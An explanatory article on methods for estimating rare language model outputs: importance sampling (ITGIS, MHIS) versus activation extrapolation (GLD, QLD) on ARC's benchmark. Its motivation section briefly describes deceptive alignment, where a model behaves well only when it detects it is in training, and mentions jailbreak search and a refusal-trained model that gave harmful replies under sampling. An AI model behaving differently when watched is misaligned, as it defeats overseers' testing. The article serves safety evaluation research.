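# Importance sampling versus activation extrapolation for estimating rare language model outputs

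## The problem of rare outputs and the benchmark built to study it

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model shows a defined behaviour that is too rare for ordinary testing to catch. For example, a language model might produce a certain output on one input in ten million. A few thousand test runs would probably miss it, but with enough users, somebody will see it. Webb and colleagues studied the problem for image classifiers in 2019. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed it formally for language models and built a small benchmark for comparing methods. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety.

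The benchmark compared two families of methods. Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the rare output by sampling from a changed input distribution in which that output is common, then corrects for the change. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to values inside the network, and estimates the rare output's probability from the tail of the fit. Importance sampling performed better in 2024, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reached a different ranking under other scoring rules.

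The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped that knowledge of a network's internals would help estimate its rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC's theoretical essay behind the benchmark, argues that structure found in a network could reveal a risk even where billions of sampled inputs contain no instance of it. In the 2024 result, however, the method that searches for inputs beat the one that models activations. On a first reading, this may suggest that estimating rare outputs requires rather little knowledge of the network. Whether the result counts against ARC's hope depends a good deal on what the methods had to estimate and with what resources.

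### The problem stated formally

Let $M$ be a model that maps each input $x$ to an output $M(x)$. An input distribution $D$ fixes how likely each input is, and a test $C$ returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it does not. Low probability estimation asks for

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

the probability that an input drawn from $D$ leads to an output that meets the test.

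ARC's running example is an AI engineering assistant. The input is a project description, the output is the action the assistant proposes, and $C$ is a "catastrophe detector" that flags any action leading to large-scale harm. In principle, $C$ can be any rule that a computer can carry out. Wu and Hilton suggest that even "the model writes buggy code" can be made an exact event by passing the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in YES.

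The probability here is over inputs. The benchmark's model is deterministic, so a given prompt always gets the same output and only the choice of prompt is random. Some other work on rare outputs treats the reply as random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold one prompt fixed and estimate how often a model that samples its replies will give a harmful one. They found that an innocent rewording of the prompt could shift this figure by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt says little about a whole population of prompts. The quantity defined above is a property of the population, so it changes with $D$ even if the network stays the same.

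### Why such small probabilities matter

Evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT alone received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of $10^{-7}$ per message would occur about 250 times a day, and one with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would occur two or three times.

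Models that look safe in a quick test can still produce harmful outputs on rare occasions. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that its developer had trained to refuse such requests. When the model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

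Jones and colleagues stress that scale is a problem even if the deployment inputs look exactly like the test inputs. Distribution shift is a separate worry. Inputs that are very rare in training can become common later, because people search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), or because the model has learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training data. Wu and Hilton single out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs of being in training, as an especially hard case. They propose choosing an input distribution $D$ wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input that could occur in deployment, and then estimating the chance of catastrophe under $D$.

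The Alignment Research Center concedes that the proposal has a weakness. A very wide distribution consists mostly of unrealistic inputs, so a low estimate under it may mean little in practice. A system triggered by only one particular input would also go undetected if the testers could neither guess nor construct that input.

### Tokens, logits and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given a string of tokens, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. This score is the token's logit. Chat products usually convert the logits into probabilities and pick the next token at random. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, a rule with the technical name of argmax, or temperature-0, sampling. The rare output in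 their benchmark is the event that one chosen token $t$, the target, comes out on top. Writing $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ on the prompt $x$, the general formula becomes

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\,].$$

Each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In the benchmark's models, the last of these lists at the final position of the prompt is a vector of 512 numbers. Multiplying it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, gives the logits. The logits therefore depend on the prompt only through those 512 numbers, and the target token has the highest logit exactly when they satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each other token. Importance sampling works with the rare event as a set of prompts, while activation extrapolation works with the same event as a region in this 512-dimensional space.

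The search for prompts also needs a way to estimate which token changes would raise the target's logit. Tokens are discrete, so a token cannot be changed slightly to measure the effect on the logit. The usual method is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network can also compute with values between 0 and 1, so the logit can be differentiated with respect to each entry. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the target's logit back to the input, gives the gradient, the rate at which the logit would change as each entry changed. The difference between the gradient's entries for two tokens at the same position is a linear estimate of the effect of swapping one for the other. With a prompt of 33 tokens and a vocabulary of 48,262, a single backward pass yields about 1.6 million of these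 estimates, which are rough because the network is not linear.

### Why counting fails

The obvious approach is naive sampling, which draws $n$ inputs from $D$, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction that produced the target. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-7}$ and the budget is 65,536 runs, the benchmark's nominal allowance. The expected number of hits is 0.0066, and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-10^{-7})^{65{,}536}$, or about 0.65%. The estimate is therefore exactly zero more than 99% of the time, and otherwise it is at least 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high.

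A usable estimate takes many more runs. For a small probability $p$, the number of hits in $n$ runs has mean $np$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so the typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing this to 10% requires 100 expected hits, which at $p = 10^{-7}$ means a billion runs, over 15,000 times the budget.

| True probability | Chance of any hit in 65,536 runs | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
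|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 48% | $10^{7}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6.3% | $10^{8}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.65% | $10^{9}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.066% | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0066% | $10^{11}$ |

Wu and Hilton point out that when a sample mean is almost always 0, it doesn't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, though the difference could decide whether a model is fit for release. In their comparison, they use the best constant guess, the same number for every target, in place of naive sampling, because naive sampling would almost never produce a hit within this budget. This is accurate for most of the range of probabilities but less so at the upper edge, where naive sampling would produce a hit nearly half the time.

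### The benchmark

Grading an estimate requires the true answer, which brute force can supply for small models. Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. All three have a width of 512 (the length of the activation vector) and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on web text and computer code.

The prompts come from eight input distributions. Each has a fixed length and draws the token at every position independently of the others.

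| Name | Tokens per prompt | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hex` | 33 | Hexadecimal characters | Development |
| `camel` | 33 | Capitalised word pieces from Python code | Development |
| `colon` | 34 | Python tokens, with a colon at the end | Development |
| `if` | 34 | Python tokens, with "if" at the start | Development |
| `caps` | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | Held out |
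| `english` | 26 | English words and punctuation | Held out |
| `spanish` | 25 | Tokens from Spanish text | Held out |
| `icl` | 29 | A repeated pattern of letters and words | Held out |

A `hex` prompt is a meaningless string, such as one that begins "aa5acbf6aad4". An `english` prompt contains real words in no sensible order, drawn according to their frequency in English text. An `icl` prompt (for "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt) gives a random word for each letter of ARCTHEORY, as in "A for American R for Return C for crack", and ends with a random letter followed by "for". A model that has picked up the pattern should continue with a word that starts with that letter.

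Because token positions are independent, the probability of a whole prompt is simply the product of its tokens' probabilities, which importance sampling needs for its correction. Tokens in real text depend on one another, and Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that assuming independence is restrictive. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, the researchers used only the `hex`, `camel`, `colon` and `if` distributions during development, and ran the methods on the other four distributions after they were final.

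Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and recorded how often each token got the highest logit. The 24 pairings of model and distribution took roughly 100 billion runs in total. For each pairing, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Under `hex`, only 159 tokens fell in that range on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used them all. This gave 5,926 probabilities to estimate, with the recorded frequencies as the true values, although the lowest frequencies rest on only about four occurrences each. The targets are ordinary, harmless tokens that stand in for outputs someone would want to prevent.

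Each method had a nominal budget of about $2^{16}$ model calls, 1/65,536 of the number used to compute the reference values. Wu and Hilton chose this budget because it is below 100,000, which all but rules out naive sampling, and because its square, $2^{32}$, is above $10^9$, which matters for Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), their main activation extrapolation method. QLD splits each of $n$ sampled activations into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pairing, which produces $n^2$ artificial activations. With 65,536 model calls, it could therefore, in theory, detect a probability of one in a billion.

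## Importance sampling guided by gradients

Importance sampling draws prompts from a changed input distribution and weights each one to correct for the change. In Wu and Hilton's two versions, the gradient of the target's logit determines which prompts are sampled more often.

### The reweighting identity

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the prompt $x$ under the input distribution $D$, and let $q(x)$ be its probability under the changed distribution, known as the proposal distribution. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]$ is 1 if the model outputs the target $t$ on $x$, and 0 otherwise. The probability to be estimated, $P$, is the sum of $p(x)$ over all prompts that produce $t$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

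$$P=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last expression is an average over prompts drawn from $q$, so sampling can estimate it. A tester draws $n$ prompts from $q$, runs the model on each, adds up the weights $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$ of the prompts that produced the target (the hits), and divides by $n$. For the identity to hold, $q$ must give some probability to every prompt that could be a hit under $p$. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals $P$, even if the proposal is a bad one. A better proposal makes a single run likely to land closer to $P$.

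The best possible proposal is $p$ restricted to the hits and scaled up to sum to 1. Every hit then has probability $p(x)/P$ and weight exactly $P$, so one draw gives the right answer. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) call this the zero-variance distribution. Nobody can use it directly, because computing the weights requires $P$, but practical proposals should imitate it by making hits common and keeping them in the same proportions as under $p$. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's project, Hilton (2025) warned against a proposal that concentrates on a tiny subset of the hits, since the others then get massive weights.

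### A worked example

Suppose the target appears only if three particular positions each hold a particular token, and each of these tokens has probability 0.01, so the target has probability $0.01^3=10^{-6}$. Now take a proposal that raises the probability of each of the three tokens to 0.5, scales down the other tokens' probabilities at those positions in proportion, and keeps the original distribution at every other position.

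One draw in eight is now a hit, since $0.5^3=1/8$. Every hit has the weight $(0.01/0.5)^3=8\times10^{-6}$, and the average comes out right: $\tfrac18\times 8\times10^{-6}=10^{-6}$.

Because all hits have the same weight, the error comes only from variation in the number of hits. For a hit rate $h$, the relative error after $n$ draws is $\sqrt{(1/h-1)/n}$. With $h=1/8$ this is $\sqrt{7/n}$, which reaches 10% at 700 draws. Naive sampling needs about $10^8$ draws for the same precision. Raising the probability of each of the three tokens to 0.9 would increase the hit rate to 73% and reduce the number of draws to about 37.

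### When the proposal misses the main route

These savings depend on knowing every way the target can arise. Suppose the target also appears when three other positions each hold a token of probability 0.02. This second route has a probability of $8\times10^{-6}$, which brings the true total to about $9\times10^{-6}$. Most of that total comes from a route that the proposal does not make more likely.

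A run of 700 draws from the original proposal (the one with the tokens at 0.5) has about a 0.6% chance of including the second route. Without it, the estimate is near $10^{-6}$, a ninth of the true value. The sample gives no sign of the problem, because there are about 90 hits with identical weights and the usual calculation gives an estimated error of about 10%.

The estimator is still unbiased, because very rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. About one run in 1,400 contains a prompt that takes the second route and has none of the three boosted tokens. This prompt's weight is about 7.8, roughly a million times that of an ordinary hit, and it raises the estimate to about 0.011, which is more than 1,000 times too high. A tester who runs the method once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

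Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the measured variance is an unreliable test of whether an importance sampling estimate has converged. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the measured variance will probably pass the test, and this size is the same for every problem, however badly the proposal fits. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, but they also give an example in which this check fails. The proposal is uniform over $N$ points, while the original distribution puts just over half of its probability on one of them. With a million points and 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance of missing that point. All the weights are then 1/2, so the estimate of a quantity whose true value is 1 is 0.5, with a measured variance of zero.

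Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for how large the sample must be, which applies as the event becomes rarer. The number of draws has to be much larger than the ratio of a hit's probability under the zero-variance distribution to its probability under $q$, evaluated for a typical hit under $p$. In the example with one route, this ratio is 8. With two routes, it is about 860,000 for most hits, whereas for naive sampling it is $1/P$, or about 110,000. The proposal that saved a factor of over 100,000 on the one-route problem is therefore worse than naive sampling on the two-route problem.

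An estimate can also be exactly zero. Beh and colleagues note that if a fraction $h$ of the proposal's draws are hits, the chance of getting none in $n$ draws is $(1-h)^n$. With 65,536 draws and a hit rate of $10^{-5}$, this chance is 52%. Zero estimates occurred on the benchmark, mostly for the rarest targets.

A standard precaution against extreme weights is to include the original distribution as one component of the proposal, as Hesterberg (1995) recommends in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a tenth of the draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10. This limits the effect of a rare, heavily weighted hit, but it wouldn't find the second route in the example, where the largest weight is already below 10. Neither of the benchmark's two methods includes such a component. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on the technique, says that importance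 sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. On a finite set of prompts the variance is always finite, though it can be large enough to make the estimate useless.

### ITGIS: one adjustment for each token position

The proposal in the worked example relied on knowing which tokens mattered, whereas Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to look for them. It keeps the token positions independent and changes only how likely each token is at each position.

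The gradient's linear estimates of how each token swap would affect the target's logit vary from prompt to prompt, so ITGIS averages them. The score of token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$s_i(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')\big]_{i,v},$$

the average gradient entry for that token over prompts drawn from the proposal. The proposal then reweights each token exponentially by its score:

$$q_i(v)\propto p_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

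This form is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $T$, which is unrelated to the temperature at which a chatbot samples its replies. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the proposal multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring token against the other by $e^2\approx7.4$ at $T=1$, by about 55 at $T=0.5$, and by only 1.5 at $T=5$. A high temperature therefore keeps $q$ close to $p$, while a low one concentrates $q$ on the highest-scoring tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, as in the worked example, would require its score to exceed that of the other tokens by about $4.6\,T$.

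The two definitions are circular, since the scores are averages over $q$ and $q$ depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this by updating them in turn. All scores start at zero, which makes the first proposal equal to $p$, and the method then repeats the following steps 256 times:

1. Compute the token probabilities at each position from the current scores.
2. Draw a batch of 256 prompts from this proposal and run the model forwards and backwards on each.
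3. Average the batch's gradients.
4. Update the scores to a moving average of all the batch gradients so far, in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
5. Compute the batch's own importance sampling estimate, using the proposal that generated it.

The final output is the plain average of the 256 batch estimates. The moving average reduces noise in the scores while quickly reducing the influence of old batches. Late in the run, the newest batch contributes about 10% of a score, and those more than 22 batches old contribute less than 10% in total.

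Each batch estimate is unbiased because ITGIS fixes the proposal before drawing the batch, so their average is unbiased too. However, the early batches count as much as the late ones, even though the early proposals are poor. The first batch is naive sampling with 256 prompts. If the first 20 batches contain no hits and the rest are accurate, the result is about 8% too low.

The number of positions causes a larger loss of efficiency. The weight of a prompt is the product of the ratios $p_i/q_i$ over all its positions, including those that have no effect on the target. Noise in the scores makes $q_i$ differ from $p_i$ at those positions too. If 30 irrelevant positions each raise the mean squared weight by 10%, together they raise it by a factor of $1.1^{30}$, or about 17, and the number of draws needed for a given precision grows in roughly the same proportion.

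### Why ITGIS misses interactions

ITGIS scores each token by its average effect, which can hide effects that depend on the rest of the prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are equal. The gradient at the last position then favours whichever token is second to last, such as "cat" in one prompt and "dog" in another. These effects cancel when averaged over many prompts, so no token stands out.

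Better scores would not solve the problem, because no proposal with independent positions can represent the condition that two tokens match, whatever they are. If the target appears only when three separate pairs of positions match, and each position holds one of 100 equally likely tokens, the probability is again $10^{-6}$. A proposal that gives all 100 tokens equal probability is the same as $p$, so it gains nothing over naive sampling.

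A proposal can produce more matches by favouring one token, for example by giving "cat" a probability of 0.5 at all six positions. About one draw in 62 is then a hit. Nearly all of these hits are three pairs of "cat", an outcome that accounts for only a millionth of the target's true probability. With 65,536 draws, almost three runs in four would give an estimate of about $3\times10^{-10}$, which is too low by a factor of more than 3,000. This is the missed-route failure again, but here it is caused by the restriction to independent positions, so tuning would not remove it.

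In the 2024 comparison, ITGIS had a lower average loss on the 1-layer model than the alternative described next, but a higher one on the 2- and 4-layer models. Wu and Hilton believe that linear functions approximate larger models less well and that interactions between tokens matter more in them.

### MHIS: a random walk through whole prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the prompt as a whole. The score is the target's logit itself, and the proposal distribution is

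$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\exp(M_t(x)/T)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)\right],$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with matching pairs, this distribution favours every prompt with matches, whichever tokens they involve.

We can't draw from this $q$ directly because it doesn't split into separate distributions for each position, and $Z$ is a sum over too many prompts to compute. MHIS therefore uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a random walk from prompt to prompt that, in the long run, visits each prompt with a frequency proportional to $q$.

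The walk starts from a prompt drawn from $p$. At each step, the method picks one position $i$ at random and computes the gradient $g$ of the target's logit with respect to the token at that position. It then draws a replacement token $v$ with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\exp(g_v/T)$, so it tends to suggest tokens that should raise the logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to construct jailbreak prompts.

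The walk doesn't accept every suggestion. Let $x'$ be the suggested prompt and let $\phi(x'\mid x)$ be the probability of suggesting it from $x$. The acceptance ratio is

$$r=\frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)}=\frac{p_i(x'_i)}{p_i(x_i)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x')-M_t(x)}{T}\right)\cdot\frac{\phi(x\mid x')}{\phi(x'\mid x)}.$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the walk moves to $x'$. Otherwise it moves with probability $r$, and if it stays at $x$, $x$ counts again. The unknown $Z$ cancels because $q$ appears only as a ratio. If the logit were exactly linear in the token at position $i$, the factors on the right would cancel, so $r$ would always be 1 and the walk would accept every suggestion. Rejections correct for the error in the gradient's linear estimate, so MHIS can use gradients to find promising moves without relying on their accuracy.

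MHIS runs 32 independent walks in parallel. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each (the burn-in period), because early prompts depend too much on the starting point, and records the next 2,048. This gives 65,536 recorded prompts and 98,304 in total, one and a half times the nominal budget. The recorded prompts are far from independent, because each differs from the previous one in its walk by at most one token. With a 33-token prompt, MHIS proposes a change to each position about 31 times per walk during the burn-in and 62 times afterwards.

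A walk can also get trapped because it changes only one token at a time. To get from two "cat" tokens to two "dog" tokens, it must pass through a prompt where the tokens don't match and the target's logit is lower. At a low temperature, it will seldom accept such a step. Different walks may then settle in different regions, and 32 walks can leave many ways of producing the target unexplored. MHIS can represent interactions that ITGIS cannot, but a finite walk may still miss most of them.

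### Weights and the missing constant

From the definition of $q$, the weight of a prompt is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=Z\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The last line of the pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's appendix gives the weight as $\exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z$, which is the inverse of the correct weight and appears to be a misprint. Prompts with a high target logit are more common under $q$ than under $p$, so their weights must be smaller.

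MHIS still needs a value for $Z$. Averaging $\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$ over $q$ gives exactly $1/Z$, so the same recorded prompts can supply it at no further cost. Substituting this estimate of $Z$ into the formula gives

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_{j:\,M(x_j)=t}\exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}.$$

The numerator sums the weights of the recorded hits and the denominator sums the weights of all recorded prompts, so the estimate is the hits' share of the total weight.

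With this shortcut, the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because both sums are random and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that estimates with weights normalised in this way are biased. The walk adds more bias, since after a finite burn-in its prompts follow $q$ only approximately. MHIS is therefore unbiased only in the limit of an infinitely long walk, although Parulekar and Liu describe both of the benchmark's importance sampling methods as unbiased in principle. According to Wu and Hilton, the way of estimating $Z$ makes little difference in practice, and most of the error comes from other steps.

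### Choosing the temperature

A simplified case shows why MHIS is sensitive to the temperature $T$. Suppose the target has probability $10^{-6}$, and its logit is 10 on every hit and 0 on every other prompt. The share of hits under $q$ then depends on $T$ as follows.

| Temperature $T$ | Factor by which $q$ favours a hit, $e^{10/T}$ | Share of hits under $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 87 | 0.009% |
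| 1.00 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.67 | 3 million | 75% |
| 0.45 | 4.5 billion | 99.98% |
| 0.30 | $3\times10^{14}$ | over 99.9999% |

At 2.24, a run of 65,536 independent draws would contain only about six hits. At 0.30, every draw would be a hit, and the formula above would return 1, which is a million times too high. For the ratio to be accurate, the sample must include both hits and ordinary prompts, because the ordinary prompts supply nearly all of the total weight.

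On a real model the target's logit varies from hit to hit, which is another reason to avoid low temperatures. In most natural hits the target's logit may be only slightly higher than any other token's, but the proposal favours the hits where it is highest. The proposal also favours prompts on which the target's logit is high but another token's is higher, and these are not hits. Both methods have this weakness because they are guided by the target's logit instead of its lead over the other tokens.

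Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and chose one for each of the 48 combinations of method, model and input distribution. To avoid tuning on the test cases, they picked the temperature with the lowest loss on 100 randomly chosen tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Naive sampling can measure probabilities of this size with a moderate amount of compute, so a tester could choose a temperature the same way for a model whose rare outputs are unknown.

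The approach assumes that a temperature suited to these more common tokens also works for tokens that may be thousands of times rarer, which isn't guaranteed. In the simplified case, a hundredfold drop in the target's probability would reduce the share of hits at $T=0.67$ from 75% to 3%, and a lower temperature would then work better. Wu and Hilton think that tuning on more tokens, and on rarer ones, would probably have improved both methods moderately.

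The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.30 to 5.00 for ITGIS and from 0.67 to 3.34 for MHIS. On the `icl` prompts, which repeat a pattern of letters and words, ITGIS did best at 0.45 on the 1-layer model, 0.30 on the 2-layer model and 3.34 on the 4-layer model. On the hexadecimal strings of `hex`, its best temperatures for the same three models were 1.00, 1.50 and 5.00. At temperatures as high as those for the 4-layer model, the proposal barely differs from $p$, which suggests that average gradients were a poor guide to these targets in that model. MHIS temperatures stayed between 0.67 and 1.00 on both distributions.

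### Stronger samplers that the benchmark left out

ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple importance samplers. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced ones might have done better, and says it didn't implement them because it was more excited about activation extrapolation. The 2024 scores are therefore evidence of what these two samplers can do, and other importance samplers could do considerably better.

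The main candidate ARC names is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from Zhao and colleagues. It builds many token sequences in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, a learned "twist function" rates how promising each partial sequence is, and the method clones the promising ones and drops the others. It records the average weight at each step, and the product of these averages estimates the normalising constant of the target distribution. If a finished prompt scores 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, that constant is exactly $P$.

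The ideal twist function gives the probability that a partial prompt, completed at random, will produce the target. In the first worked example, this probability is $10^{-6}$ at the start, $10^{-4}$ once the first of the three tokens is in place, and $10^{-2}$ after the second. A sampler with these values would clone promising partial prompts before they were complete. It could also handle the case of two equal tokens by choosing the last token based on the one before it. An inaccurate twist function makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased, which is an advantage over MHIS.

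However, the twist function has to be learned, and on this benchmark there would be very few hits to learn it from. Something like a twist function is still necessary. Wu and Hilton point out that the text-infilling form of an earlier sequential Monte Carlo method (Lew et al., 2023) would have no advantage over naive sampling when all tokens except the last are independent.

Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues applied to image classifiers, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It might first estimate how often the target's logit comes within some distance of the highest logit, then how often those prompts come within a smaller distance, and so on until the target has the highest logit. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each would give a probability of $10^{-6}$. According to the Alignment Research Center, this could work on the benchmark's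 prompts too, though it still has to find prompts that produce the target.

Later work has extended importance sampling to whole replies, whose probability comes from the model's random choice of words. Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution by adding a steering vector to the model's activations, which makes harmful replies more common, and then reweight those replies to estimate how often the original model would produce them. Parulekar and Liu report that this method takes far fewer samples than naive sampling. They also cite Dorman and colleagues (2026), who use a random walk over complete texts, similar to MHIS's random walk over prompts. Neither approach has a score on the 2024 benchmark.

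## Activation extrapolation from the last layer

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to activations or logits from ordinary prompts instead of searching for prompts that produce the target. The estimate is the share of the fitted distribution where the target has the highest logit. Wu and Hilton call these methods non-constructive because they estimate a probability without finding an example.

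The approach needs only prompts sampled from the input distribution $D$, not their probabilities. The Alignment Research Center points out that its two activation methods would therefore work unchanged on prompts written by another language model.

### The assumed tail

The drawback is that the estimate depends on a part of the distribution where the tester has little or no data. Suppose some quantity has to rise five standard deviations above its mean for the model to output the target. If the quantity is Gaussian (a bell curve), the probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If it instead follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which is a similar curve with heavier tails, the probability is $6.6\times10^{-4}$, about 2,300 times as high. Yet the two distributions have almost the same probability within two standard deviations of the mean, 95.4%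 and 95.1%.

A sample of 65,536 would settle this case, since the Student-t distribution would put about 43 points beyond five standard deviations. But beyond the largest values in any sample, the estimate comes only from the assumed shape of the distribution. More data makes the fitted parameters more precise, but doesn't help if the assumed family of distributions has the wrong tail.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

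Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest version, which Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each sampled prompt, it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit:

$$\Delta_t(x)=M_t(x)-\max_i M_i(x).$$

This gap is negative on ordinary prompts and zero when the model outputs the target. GLD computes the gap's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and estimates the target's probability as the chance that a Gaussian variable with these parameters is at least zero. For example, with a mean of $-12$ and a standard deviation of 2.4, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If the standard deviation were 10% larger, the estimate would be $2.7\times10^{-6}$, almost ten times as high.

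The version that Wu and Hilton ran on the benchmark is more flexible. Its output is

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2+b\right)+c,$$

with the constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ chosen to minimise the loss across all the targets of an input distribution. The formula follows the height of the bell curve, which far from the mean shrinks in much the same way as the area beyond it. Since the constants can stretch and shift the curve, the gap doesn't have to be exactly Gaussian. It would be enough for the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ to track how rare each target is. Even so, GLD did barely better than the best constant guess.

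Other Gaussian fits also failed. Hilton recalls that the team first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution did not predict its tails well. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a thesis that extends the 2024 work, Wu (2025) describes the activations as highly non-Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible values. The team also tried propagating means and covariances through the layers, which performed badly for the same reason.

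In a Gaussian distribution, uncorrelated components are also independent, so a tester can split each sample into two uncorrelated parts and treat them separately. According to Hilton, this split was the Gaussian model's main benefit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps the split but uses the sampled values of each part directly, without assuming they follow a Gaussian distribution.

### QLD: whitening and choosing a direction

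QLD starts with $n$ sampled prompts and records the vector $v$ of 512 activations that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. It computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors, finds a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top=\Sigma$, and converts each vector to

$$u=A^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

This step, known as whitening, gives the sample a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, so the components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. A transformer's raw activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, as Parulekar and Liu confirmed for the benchmark's three models. Without whitening, a few dimensions would therefore dominate any measure of distance.

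Let $S$ be the set of whitened vectors for which the target has the highest logit. One linear inequality for each rival token defines $S$, so $S$ is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

QLD next looks for the point of $S$ closest to the origin, which Wu and Hilton call the shortest accepting vector. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target. Its direction, written as a unit vector $d$, is the one along which QLD cuts the samples:

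$$a=(d\cdot u)\,d,\qquad b=u-a.$$

The vector $u$ is the sum $a+b$, where $a$ is the part along $d$ and $b$ is the part perpendicular to $d$. Because the space is whitened, $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated across the sample.

Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying several others, including the direction in which the target's logit rises fastest and the average of a standard Gaussian restricted to $S$.

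### Counting the recombined pairs

QLD now treats $a$ and $b$ as independent. If they are, the $a$ from one prompt could just as well have occurred with the $b$ from another, so every pairing is a legitimate artificial sample. Hilton's illustration is a red triangle and a blue circle, from which one can also construct a blue triangle and a red circle. The estimate is the share of all pairings that produce the target:

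$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\}.$$

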